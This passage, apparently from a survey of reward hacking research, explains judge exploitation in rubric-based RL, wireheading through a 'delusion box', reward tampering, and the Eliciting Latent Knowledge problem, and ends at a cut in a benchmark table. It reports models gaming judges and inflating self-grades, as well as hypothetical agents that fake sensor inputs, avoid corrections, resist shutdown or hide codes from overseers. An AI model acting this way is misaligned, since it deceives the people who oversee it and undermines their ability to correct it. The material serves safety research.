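Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a better judge helps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. At regular checkpoints, the team counted how many of the criteria that the training judge had just begun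 to credit all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Medical, rejected credits | Science, rejected credits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing after the panel's scores had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, this policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, in similar proportions. They gave credit when a response met half of a two-part criterion, implied something it should have stated, or only mentioned the right topic.

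Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without using the panel. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same responses without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. But the panel used the same rubrics, so the gap can't show whether a rubric has the wrong criteria.

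The rubrics did have that problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's response on 86% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78% when it compared the responses without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain. Facts worth mentioning are easier to list than every way of being wrong or long-winded, so the trained model raised its score by adding more content. This explanation rests on correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it by changing the weights.

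Other work from 2026 tries to strengthen the judge or the list. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports that judges trained to reason before giving a verdict produce better policies than judges that don't. But with enough training, a policy with 8 billion parameters learned patterns that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. *RubricArmor* repairs faulty criteria before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the list at each training step.

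A stronger judge reduces the problem, and a better list should reduce it further, but neither has removed it. Most of this evidence comes from comparing one language model's verdicts with those of a stronger one, which can't reveal errors that both models make.

### Text world models that issue the reward

An agent that shops online or operates a computer needs an environment to practise in as well as a judge. Real websites are slow, and a wrong click may permanently delete something. A text world model predicts in words what each action would produce, such as a web page or an error message. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, survey such models and report an accuracy of about 99% per step in some simple text environments. At that rate, if errors were independent, about a quarter of 30-step runs would contain at least one. Where an environment follows exact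 rules, developers can have a language model write a program that simulates it, which makes the results repeatable.

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, a system whose text world model also issues the reward. The world model is a language model with 8 billion parameters. At each step, it receives the task, the history so far, the agent's latest action and a few similar past experiences. It reasons about what the action would do, then outputs the next state and a reward. The reward is 1 if the agent has completed the task at the final step and 0 otherwise. The same model also generates new tasks, starting from ones on which the agent succeeds only some of the time.

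The team then tested the agents in three real benchmark environments: WebShop (online shopping), ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and WebArena (working websites). The table shows success rates for one agent, Llama-3.1-8B, trained with GRPO.

| Where the agent trained | Real steps taken | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
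| DreamGym | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

Skills learned in simulation transferred to the real environments. The team trained three agents with two algorithms each. On WebArena, where large-scale training on the real sites is impractical, DreamGym agents succeeded on 9% to 15% of tasks, compared with 5% to 7% for agents trained on the real sites. On ALFWorld, all six DreamGym agents did somewhat worse than their counterparts trained in the real environment, but after a short period of real training they usually did better.

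Three things tie the simulated reward to reality. First, the world model learned from recordings of real environments. Second, it retrieves past experiences from a store that began with real ones. Removing that store lowered success from 63.9% to 59.2% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 9.7% on WebArena. The store also fills up with simulated experiences, so its tie to reality weakens over time. Third, the optional final stage replaces the simulated reward with the real one. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* warns that a stand-in for the real world that is confidently wrong can be worse than none.

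As in World-VLA-Loop, the same network produces the prediction and the reward, so both are likely to be wrong together. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 100 simulated runs for consistency and factual errors, but those grades don't show how often a simulated success would have been a real one. The choice of tasks also depends on the simulated reward. A task with erratic verdicts produces a mix of passes and failures, just like a task of the right difficulty.

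### Rewarding correct predictions

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a different method, RWML, which rewards the agent for predicting its environment. A language model predicts what it will see after an action. A separate model turns the prediction and the real observation into embeddings, and the prediction earns a reward of 1 if the embeddings are close enough and 0 otherwise. The same language model later acts as the agent.

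DreamGym uses a model's prediction that the task is complete as the reward. RWML instead rewards predictions that match a real observation, whether or not the task succeeds. A correct prediction that a drawer will stay shut gets the same reward as a correct prediction that it will open.

This training raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%. When a language-model judge compared the predictions with the real observations instead, the success rate was 14.5% with pass-or-fail verdicts and 3.6% with partial credit. The judge sometimes rewarded predictions that showed no real understanding of the environment. A control run that used the same data and amount of training but rewarded any well-formed output reached 15.1%, which suggests that the gain came from learning to predict.

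### Random rewards as a control

Che, Yan and colleagues (September 2026) tested that explanation with stricter controls in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* They trained Qwen2.5-7B in three ways that differed only in the reward. The first rewarded predictions that matched the true next observation. The second compared each prediction with a real observation from some other moment, so the target was usually wrong. The third assigned rewards by coin flip, regardless of the prediction.

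The table gives results on ALFWorld when the agent can choose from a list of valid actions. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, and pass@64 is the share of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Reward | Correct predictions | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
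| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on mismatched observations made the model much worse at prediction but kept 89% of the gain in pass@1. The coin flip kept 73% of the gain and gave the highest pass@64. Correct targets raised pass@1 by about seven points over the coin flip. This advantage disappeared when the agent had to write its actions without a list, where pass@1 was 9.0% with true observations and 14.3% with the coin flip.

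The coin flip also worked on VisualWebArena, where the agent sees screenshots of websites. Pass@64 rose from 34.8% to 39.8%, or ten more tasks out of 201, while pass@1 rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%. On hard tasks, pass@64 is very sensitive to small changes in the success rate per attempt. An agent that solves a task in 1% of attempts has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64, and at 2% the chance is 73%.

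It is odd that random rewards help at all. In the simplest form of policy training, each update is proportional to $A\,\nabla \log \pi(y)$, where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ and $A$ is its weight. If $A$ doesn't depend on $y$, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}[A]\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \mathbb{E}[A]\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The gain must therefore come from something else in the procedure. Che and colleagues describe how behaviour changed without settling the cause. On ALFWorld, the share of steps on which the agent failed to carry out any action fell from 63% to between 14% and 20% under all three rewards. The agents also got stuck in loops far less often.

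The RWML control may have gained so little because GRPO doesn't update the policy when every response in a group gets the same reward, which happens once every output is well formed. If coin flips set the rewards for eight responses instead, all the rewards match less than 1% of the time, so the policy keeps changing. If this explanation is right, a fair control has to match the spread of the rewards as well as the data and the length of training.

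A rise in success under a learned reward therefore doesn't show that the reward carried useful information. To find out, researchers need to train a second policy on scrambled or random rewards and see how much of the gain remains. Chen and colleagues removed DreamGym's reasoning, its store of experiences and its task generator one at a time, but kept the model's verdicts in every test. Replacing those verdicts with random ones would show how much the agents learned from them and how much they gained from practice alone.

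## The delusion box: an agent that can alter what it observes

The language model that answered "Thought Process:" exploited a mistake its judge was already making. An agent with more control over its surroundings could instead change what reaches its evaluator, for example by taping a photograph of a full shelf over the camera. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) explores this possibility for ideal agents with unlimited computing power, as a thought experiment. The main theoretical case for rewarding a world model's belief instead of a sensor reading comes from replies to that paper. That case depends on having an accurate world model and a way to find the target state inside it.

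### Which agents use the box

A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the environment and a short program to the box. The environment produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be fairly sure the box exists, and ask what four kinds of agent would do with it.

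The reward-seeking agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of each observation. It can program the box to replace that number with 1. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, which allows for full reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once

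$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work needs to be 67% sure that the box exists. One that expects 0.9 needs to be 91% sure.

The goal-seeking agent receives utility once, when its observations match a goal, and each step of delay halves the amount. Suppose the box can display the right observations in three steps, while real work takes ten. Using the box yields $2^{-3}$ if the box exists, and real work yields $2^{-10}$. The agent therefore uses the box if the probability $p$ it assigns to the box existing is above 1 in 128.

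The prediction-seeking agent earns utility by predicting its next observation correctly. It also uses the box, because it can program the box to show a blank screen forever and then predict every observation correctly. The knowledge-seeking agent earns utility by ruling out possible environments. It has no lasting use for the box, because the box shows only what the agent programs it to show, which reveals nothing about the world outside.

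Ring and Orseau argue for these claims but don't fully prove them. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) prove a simpler version for reward-seekers. If a manipulating action is always available and always earns a reward of 1, and honest work earns at most $r < 1$ per step, then each honest step earns the agent at least $1-r$ less than manipulating would.

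They also trained two small language models using the models' own grades as the reward. On a summarising task, one model's grades rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. With outside grading, accuracy was about 0.20. When the model still graded itself but the grades didn't affect its reward, they exceeded accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when they were the reward, so part of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence.

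An agent that uses the box may still care about the outside world. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can alter the agent's program. In a simplified case, the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because the box gives full reward as long as the program stays intact. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that such an agent would have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

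### Scoring what the model infers

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) replied that an agent's utility should come from its model of the environment. The agent infers the model from its observations and actions, then uses it to infer the environment's state and computes utility from that state. Hibbard gives the example of an owner who cares about dogs that are out of sight. The owner believes the dogs are resting in the kitchen, and watching a film doesn't change that belief because the owner knows the film is make-believe.

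To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the cup robot can either try to put the cup on the shelf, which works 80% of the time, or press a button that makes the camera show a cup on the shelf. If it presses the button, there is still a 5% chance that the cup is actually on the shelf because someone else put it there.

Let $G$ be the target state, $a$ the action and $o$ the image. Bayes' rule gives the robot's belief after it receives the image:

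$$P(G \mid o,a) = \frac{P(o \mid G,a)\,P(G \mid a)}{P(o \mid G,a)\,P(G \mid a) + P(o \mid \neg G,a)\,P(\neg G \mid a)}.$$

If the model correctly predicts the button's effect, it predicts the same image whether or not the cup is there, so both values of $P(o \mid \cdot)$ are 1 and the belief stays at 0.05. If the model instead treats the camera as reliable after the button press, with one false image in 1,000, the belief rises to $0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.001)$, or about 0.98.

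| Action | Cup on shelf | Average reward from the image | From the belief, model right about the button | From the belief, model wrong about the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place the cup | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Press the button | 5% | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.98 |

A robot rewarded for the image presses the button, while one rewarded for an accurate belief places the cup. This holds for any device that changes only observations. Averaged over the images an action might produce, an accurate model's later belief equals the probability that the action brings about the target state:

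$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,P(G \mid o,a) = P(G \mid a).$$

With the wrong model, the result depends on how the robot learns. A robot that plans with the model would predict only a 5% chance of success from pressing the button, so it would still place the cup. But a policy trained by trial and error would receive a reward of 0.98 whenever it happened to press the button, so training would make it press the button more often. So for the trained policies in the earlier cases, a belief is a safe reward only if the model has learned what the button does.

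In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent can learn this. The agent earns 1 for each correct prediction of a true-or-false variable, which keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. By watching the variable, the agent can predict three steps out of four with certainty and guess the fourth, so it earns 0.875 per step on average. With the box always on, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5. If it turns the box on briefly and then off, the observation returns to its earlier value. Something outside the box must have stored that value, so the agent can distinguish the variable from its observation of it.

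Hibbard's agents avoid the box because they need information. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation, so it no longer has this reason to avoid the box. The argument also relies on two small examples rather than a general proof.

### Drawing the routes to reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates two kinds of tampering. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the evaluator, such as by editing its code or the feedback that trains it. In input tampering, the agent leaves the evaluator alone and corrupts the information it receives. The delusion box and the simulated hand that blocked the camera are both examples of input tampering. A robot that opens the wrong drawer does neither, because the camera correctly shows what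 happened.

Causal influence diagrams help show which designs encourage tampering. A square stands for an action, a circle for a fact about the world and a diamond for a reward. An arrow means one thing can affect another.

The cup robot's actions can affect its reward in three ways. The intended way is to move the cup, which changes the camera image that determines the reward. The robot can also affect the reward without moving the cup, either by changing the evaluator's code or by altering the camera lens, which changes the image.

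In a causal diagram, an agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward. Designers can therefore remove an incentive by cutting the path. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, since the reward might not respond to that influence in practice. This analysis also requires the arrows to represent real causes. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives pairs of diagrams that imply the same probabilities, but only one diagram in each pair shows the incentives correctly.

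### Scoring future plans with today's evaluator

A standard agent plans for the rewards it will actually receive, including those from an evaluator it has altered. If $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\theta_t$ is the evaluator's code at that step, the agent at step $k$ chooses actions to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{t>k} R(s_t;\theta_t).$$

Current reward function optimisation, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber, replaces $\theta_t$ with $\theta_k$, the evaluator's code today:

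$$\sum_{t>k} R(s_t;\theta_k).$$

A plan to rewrite the evaluator so that it always awards full marks now scores badly if the cup stays on the floor. The evaluator's future code no longer affects the reward directly, but it still does so indirectly, because a changed evaluator will change the agent's later actions. Designers have to decide whether the agent should take this indirect effect into account.

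Everitt and colleagues illustrate the choice with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the evaluator mistakenly rewards rocks at first. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the evaluator. Two other squares let the agent change the evaluator's settings directly.

A standard agent sets the evaluator to reward both objects and collects both. An agent that uses its current evaluator but plans for later changes to it avoids the user, because the correction would stop it from collecting rocks. An agent that ignores later changes plans as if its current evaluator will never change, so it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the settings. It receives the correction and collects diamonds.

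Both versions assume that the evaluator is private, meaning that its code affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the code, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. Both also assume that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on the evaluator's future settings. The version that plans for changes also assumes that the evaluator's code reveals nothing about how the world will behave. Otherwise, the agent might alter the code to learn something from the user's reaction.

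Another design treats the user's feedback as evidence about fixed preferences. The agent gains nothing by steering the feedback toward an easy goal, but it may still benefit from more informative feedback and could press the user for it. Designers must also specify in advance how feedback, including feedback the agent has corrupted, reflects preferences.

None of these designs stops the agent from earning reward by putting a fake image in front of the lens, since today's evaluator would also give that image the highest score. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues turn to Hibbard's proposal and have the evaluator read the world model's internal state. But the agent could then raise its reward by changing the world model. They prevent that in the same way, by scoring plans with today's world model and ignoring later changes to it. This requires a fixed evaluator and a private world model.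 An agent that instead plans for the changes may resist further training of its world model.

| Design | Incentive it removes | Incentive that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Today's evaluator, planning for changes | Rewriting the evaluator for easy rewards | Blocking corrections; faking inputs |
| Today's evaluator, ignoring changes | Influencing the evaluator at all | Faking inputs |
| Learning fixed preferences from feedback | Steering feedback toward an easy goal | Pressing the user for information; faking inputs |
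| Today's world model, ignoring changes, with rewards for beliefs | Faking inputs; influencing the world model | Seeking beliefs that the evaluator misreads |

Retraining the world model can also break a belief-based reward, even without any tampering. Suppose the current model records 90% confidence that the cup is on the shelf as (0.9, 0.1), and the retrained model records the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). An evaluator fitted to the old model would then reward the robot for keeping the cup off the shelf. Engineers who retrain a world model, as several of the earlier repairs require, may therefore need to refit any evaluator that reads its internal state.

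### Trying the idea in small environments

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a training method that uses the agent's current evaluator to decide which experiences to learn from. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the program trains two copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It scores both copies with the agent's current reward model and value estimates. If the copy trained with the experience scores lower, the program discards the experience.

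Across seven small simulated environments, agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents learned to exploit the flaws. The method needs some initial data free of reward hacking. In one environment, 300 steps of training on such data were enough, but without any, the method did no better than ordinary training. It also can't reject an exploit that the current reward model already scores highly.

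One of the environments, Tomato Watering, contains a simple delusion box. The agent has to keep tomatoes watered, but a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. The method scores plans with the current evaluator, but this prevented the exploit only when the researchers also gave it a transition model that tracked the real tomatoes and accurately represented what the bucket did.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models in a text version of the same environment. GPT-5-mini earned an average observed reward of 13.3 but a true reward of 3.4. But the prompts didn't describe the task, so this gap doesn't show that the model would choose the bucket over a goal it had been given.

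### An accurate model and a way to read it

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that the remedy needs an accurate model, but argues that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may be shot while drying their hair. This reply is fair for mistakes that lower the reward, since training discourages them, but weaker for mistakes that raise it, because training can teach a policy to seek them out, as happened when the VizDoom controller made its model's fireballs disappear.

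The observations must also contain enough information. Everitt and colleagues point out that a belief can't contain more information than the history of actions and observations it is based on. If nothing the robot observes ever depends on whether the cup is on the shelf, training a model to predict observations doesn't push it to keep track of the cup.

Even when the model keeps track of the target state, designers have to say which part of the model stands for it. Hibbard starts with a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and assumes a program can match it to something in the learned model. In the worked examples, the match is a single true-or-false variable, but in a large neural network it may be a pattern spread across thousands of unlabelled numbers. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) gives a rule for preserving an agent's care for others but leaves open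 whether a large model forms the description of the situation that the rule needs.

Designers could train a classifier on the model's internal state, using situations that people have labelled. *Stable Pointers to Value II* explains that the classifier should reject a video of a bridge played in front of the camera, because the model's state contains no bridge. But the classifier might learn to recognise what people label as bridge-building. That rule fits the labels at least as well as the intended one, and adding more labelled examples of the same kind can't eliminate it.

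## The SmartVault: a model that predicts what the camera will show

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents a thought experiment about the risk that such a classifier learns what people would say about a situation instead of what is true. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery, while its designers watch through a camera. The system predicts the camera's images so well that it must somehow represent whether a thief has taken the diamond or faked the picture. Extracting that information is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Experiments have since recovered some such information from language models, but a 2026 theorem shows that correct feedback during training can't guarantee honest answers.

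### How the search picks a bad plan

The SmartVault has three parts. A predictor takes the camera images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the images that the camera would record next. A second model, trained on people's ratings of such images, predicts how much people would approve of them. A search compares many action sequences, and the SmartVault carries out the one with the highest predicted approval. This is a form of current reward function optimisation, so the system still has an incentive to fake the second model's inputs.

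When a plan coordinates hundreds of machines, people can't follow it the way they can follow a simple plan, such as closing a door, so they have to judge it by the video it produces.

Suppose the search is comparing two plans (the numbers are invented). The first locks the doors, which keeps the diamond safe 95% of the time. If it fails, the video shows an empty pedestal. The second puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens while a robber walks out with the real one. Let $D$ mean that the diamond is in the vault, $v$ that the video shows a diamond, and $a$ the plan. The predictor's forecast is

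$$P(v \mid a) = P(v \mid D,a)\,P(D \mid a) + P(v \mid \neg D,a)\,P(\neg D \mid a).$$

For the locks, this is $1 \times 0.95 + 0 \times 0.05 = 0.95$. For the picture, the video shows a diamond 99.9% of the time whether or not the real one is there, so the result is 0.999 even though $P(D \mid a)$ is 0.01. If people approve whenever they see a diamond, the search chooses the picture. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing glass copy would be chosen for the same reason.

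The predictor had to account for the picture in front of the lens to forecast the video correctly. The search never uses that information, because it compares plans only by how people would rate the video. The SmartVault's predictor makes no mistake here, whereas the VizDoom agent exploited its world model's mistakes. A more accurate predictor would help the search find more plans of this kind.

### Attaching a question-answerer

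Christiano and colleagues propose adding a second output to the predictor's network, which they call the reporter. It shares the computation that works out what is happening in the vault and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked. In the example, with honest answers, the locks would score 0.95 and the picture 0.01.

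The reporter needs training data, and people can label only situations they understand. The designers could let a weak AI run the vault, because people could follow its plans and easily spot any tampering. They would train the reporter on people's answers about those situations and hope that it also answered honestly about plans nobody can follow.

Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to plain facts about the outside world, such as whether the diamond is in the room. They leave out borderline cases, such as a thief who replaces the diamond one atom at a time over many years. The reporter also doesn't have to explain the system's motives.

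### Two reporters that fit the same answers

To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, with rules that give each variable's probabilities based on the values of the variables pointing to it. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag".

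The designers want the reporter to be the direct translator. It finds the points that contain the diamond in the predictor's net, checks which of the person's categories they fall into, and answers accordingly. The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, and uses a copy of the person's net to infer what a person would conclude from them.

Let $z$ be the predictor's internal state, $v(z)$ the video it predicts and $a$ the actions. Let $H(v,a)$ be the answer a person gives after seeing the video and the actions, and $T(z)$ the translation of the predictor's state into human terms. The two reporters are

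$$R_{\text{translator}} = T(z), \qquad R_{\text{simulator}} = H(v(z),a).$$

People supply the training labels, so every label is a value of $H(v,a)$. If the predicted video is accurate, the human simulator matches every label by construction. The direct translator also matches every label if people were right every time.

| Situation | Diamond in vault | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
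| Training: a locked door stops the robber | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: the robber takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| Training: a hand visibly tapes a photograph over the lens | No | No | No |
| Later: a complicated plan swaps in a perfect copy | No | No | Yes |

Both reporters fit the training data equally well. If training produces the human simulator, the picture in front of the lens scores 0.999 again, and the search goes back to choosing plans that fool people.

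Labelling mistakes make training more likely to produce the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 situations out of 10,000, the direct translator disagrees with 10 labels and the human simulator with none. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this aside, because they think developers could make such mistakes rare and because training could still produce the simulator without them.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges that no real network reasons purely with a Bayes net. But it says a realistic network would probably do something similar at least some of the time, and that there is no apparent reason a messier network would be easier to train for honesty.

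### More sensors and harder questions

The obvious fix is to add cameras, including some that watch the others, so that a plan has to fool all of them at once. Christiano and colleagues think this is worth doing but don't want to depend on it. A capable enough search may find a plan that fools every sensor, and designers would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own system. Sending a guard to look has the same problem, because the guard is another sensor. In the worst case, the system could incapacitate the guard and write the guard's report itself.

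Another approach is to train the reporter on situations that would fool an observer but whose true outcome someone knows. For instance, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 7, 12 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer, so training penalises it.

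Training could instead produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter would do as well as the direct translator on the operator's tricks, since every trick is something a person could understand. It would still miss a plan that relies on physics no person knows, such as an obscure property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory.

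Designers could try to close this gap by using AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest, but explaining a discovery to people may still take far more computing than training a network to use it. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold might take much less computing to train than one that can also explain why each protein folds that way. The researchers want a method that adds only a little to the computing needed to train the predictor, because one that added much more would give developers a reason to skip it. Within that limit, the predictor may still use facts that people haven't learned.

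Their third proposal is to search directly for the changes to a person's Bayes net that would make its predictions most accurate. A person would then adopt the improved net and use it to label the training data. The improved net could match the predictor's accuracy, but it might no longer contain a variable for "diamond" or "robber", so a person using it could predict the video accurately without being able to say whether the diamond was in the vault.

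### Matching the predictor's concepts to human ones

Christiano and colleagues call the task of finding the correspondence between the two nets "ontology identification". Sometimes the correspondence is simple, as when a person thinks about solid objects and the predictor tracks atoms. The predictor might also use broader concepts than people do, such as laws of social behaviour that predict events without referring to any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about networks whose internal variables don't match any concept a person would recognise.

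People might still recognise the right correspondence once they saw it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our own world. Discovering the code's rules from inside the simulation might take tens of thousands of years, but someone who could watch the code run might match its parts to familiar objects much sooner. If so, that ability could help train the reporter. But Christiano and colleagues have no general procedure for recognising a match, and a search for a reporter that merely gives the right answers could still return the human simulator.

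### Penalties for complexity and the prize contest

If two reporters give the same answers in training, penalising something other than their answers might favour the honest one. A natural candidate is to penalise complexity, because the human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason. But the direct translator may be complex too, depending on how unfamiliar the predictor's concepts are.

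Suppose a model of human reasoning takes 10 million parameters. Translating from a small predictor with familiar concepts might take 1 million, and translating from a large one with strange concepts might take 100 million. A complexity penalty would favour the translator in the first case and the simulator in the second, so it could fail for the most capable predictors. A penalty on computing time also fails whenever simulating a person is faster than translating.

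Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising any reporter that works with many predictors. The human simulator works with any good predictor because it needs only the video, while the direct translator fits only one predictor's internal state. However, training could produce a human simulator that avoids the penalty by checking whether it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it isn't.

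In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and Xu worked, ran a contest for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports that the contest received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. A proposal could win a prize if it survived every counterexample published so far. The organisers then looked for new counterexamples.

| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | Counterexample |
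|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | Two situations with the same video get the same answers from a human simulator | The reporter uses the state as a random seed and describes any situation that fits the video |
| Reject reporters that help another model predict people | A human simulator contains a model of people | The reporter contains a scrambled model that is useless for any other task |
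| Reward answers that help a second AI with its own task | Honest answers carry useful information | The reporter hides a code in answers that people can't check |
| Penalise reading many of the predictor's internal numbers | People's beliefs depend on the whole video, and the truth may depend on less | Sometimes fewer numbers are enough to work out what people will believe |

Another proposal was to penalise sudden changes in the reporter's answers. In a hypothetical series of robberies, a thief raises a screen showing a fake image in front of the camera, taking one second the first time and half as long on each later attempt. The sixth attempt takes 31 milliseconds, which can fit between two frames at 30 frames per second. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the fifth and sixth attempts because they are nearly the same event. The human simulator reports a theft in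 the fifth attempt and a safe diamond in the sixth.

It is hard to define when two situations are nearly the same. Designers could compare the predictor's internal states, but a small change in a state can represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores information as sentences, adding the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly but reverses its meaning. The direct translator's answers would then change abruptly more often than the simulator's.

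The Alignment Research Center was less sure how to defeat proposals that compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it, leaving enough information to answer questions but too little to reconstruct the video. In principle, the best compression works by simulating a person and storing only what the person couldn't have guessed, which would carry over the person's mistakes. The center said it wasn't clear that any system could do the computation this requires, and thought compression would make a dishonest reporter's job harder.

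They also reported that most proposals resembled ideas they had already considered, although several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to them.

### Why demand a solution for the worst case?

Christiano and colleagues set themselves the rule that one plausible counterexample, however unlikely, is enough to reject a method. They fear that a method that works on systems of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, when there may be little time to find another. For instance, a method that relies on people noticing tricks could quickly stop working once systems become better at tricks than people are. Researchers might get no clear warning, because the failure can't happen until systems are capable enough to cause it.

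They also expected the strict standard to speed up research, because they could test an idea against a simple imagined case in an afternoon without building anything. They hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either toward a solution or toward a clear account of why the problem is hard.

The standard is limited because a counterexample shows only that a method could fail, not how often real training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly. The predictor has already inferred what is happening, so translating the result may be the most natural way to answer, whereas simulating a person takes further reasoning. This argument is stronger if networks tend to learn human concepts naturally, a claim that comes up again with the diamond-maximising agent.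 Experiments can test how reporters generalise in particular networks, but they can't rule out a different result in more capable ones.

### A diamond vault written in Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, turns the vault into a short computer program. The vault is a list that initially contains a Diamond object. A "protector" and a "robber" each run several lines of code that can add, remove or replace objects. The program then prints three measurements: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a text description that should contain the word "Diamond".

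In one example, the robber removes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard. The protector's code has already changed the vault so that it always reports full shine and prints "Diamond". This is a fake positive because all three measurements are positive but the diamond is gone, whereas in a real positive the diamond is still there.

The team generated 5,000 trusted programs, representing situations that people understand, from simple actions that never produce a fake positive. They also generated 20,000 untrusted programs, which include complicated actions. Of these, 40% were real positives, 10% were fake positives, 35% had three negative measurements and 15% had mixed results. The detection methods could use all of the programs and measurements, but for untrusted programs they never received labels for whether the diamond was still in the vault.

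A language model with 350 million parameters first learned to predict the measurements from the code, so it served as the SmartVault's predictor. The team then tried to turn it into a detector. Most of their methods fit a probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the network's internal numbers. They again used AUROC to measure how well each detector separated real positives from fake ones.

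| Method | What it learns from | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
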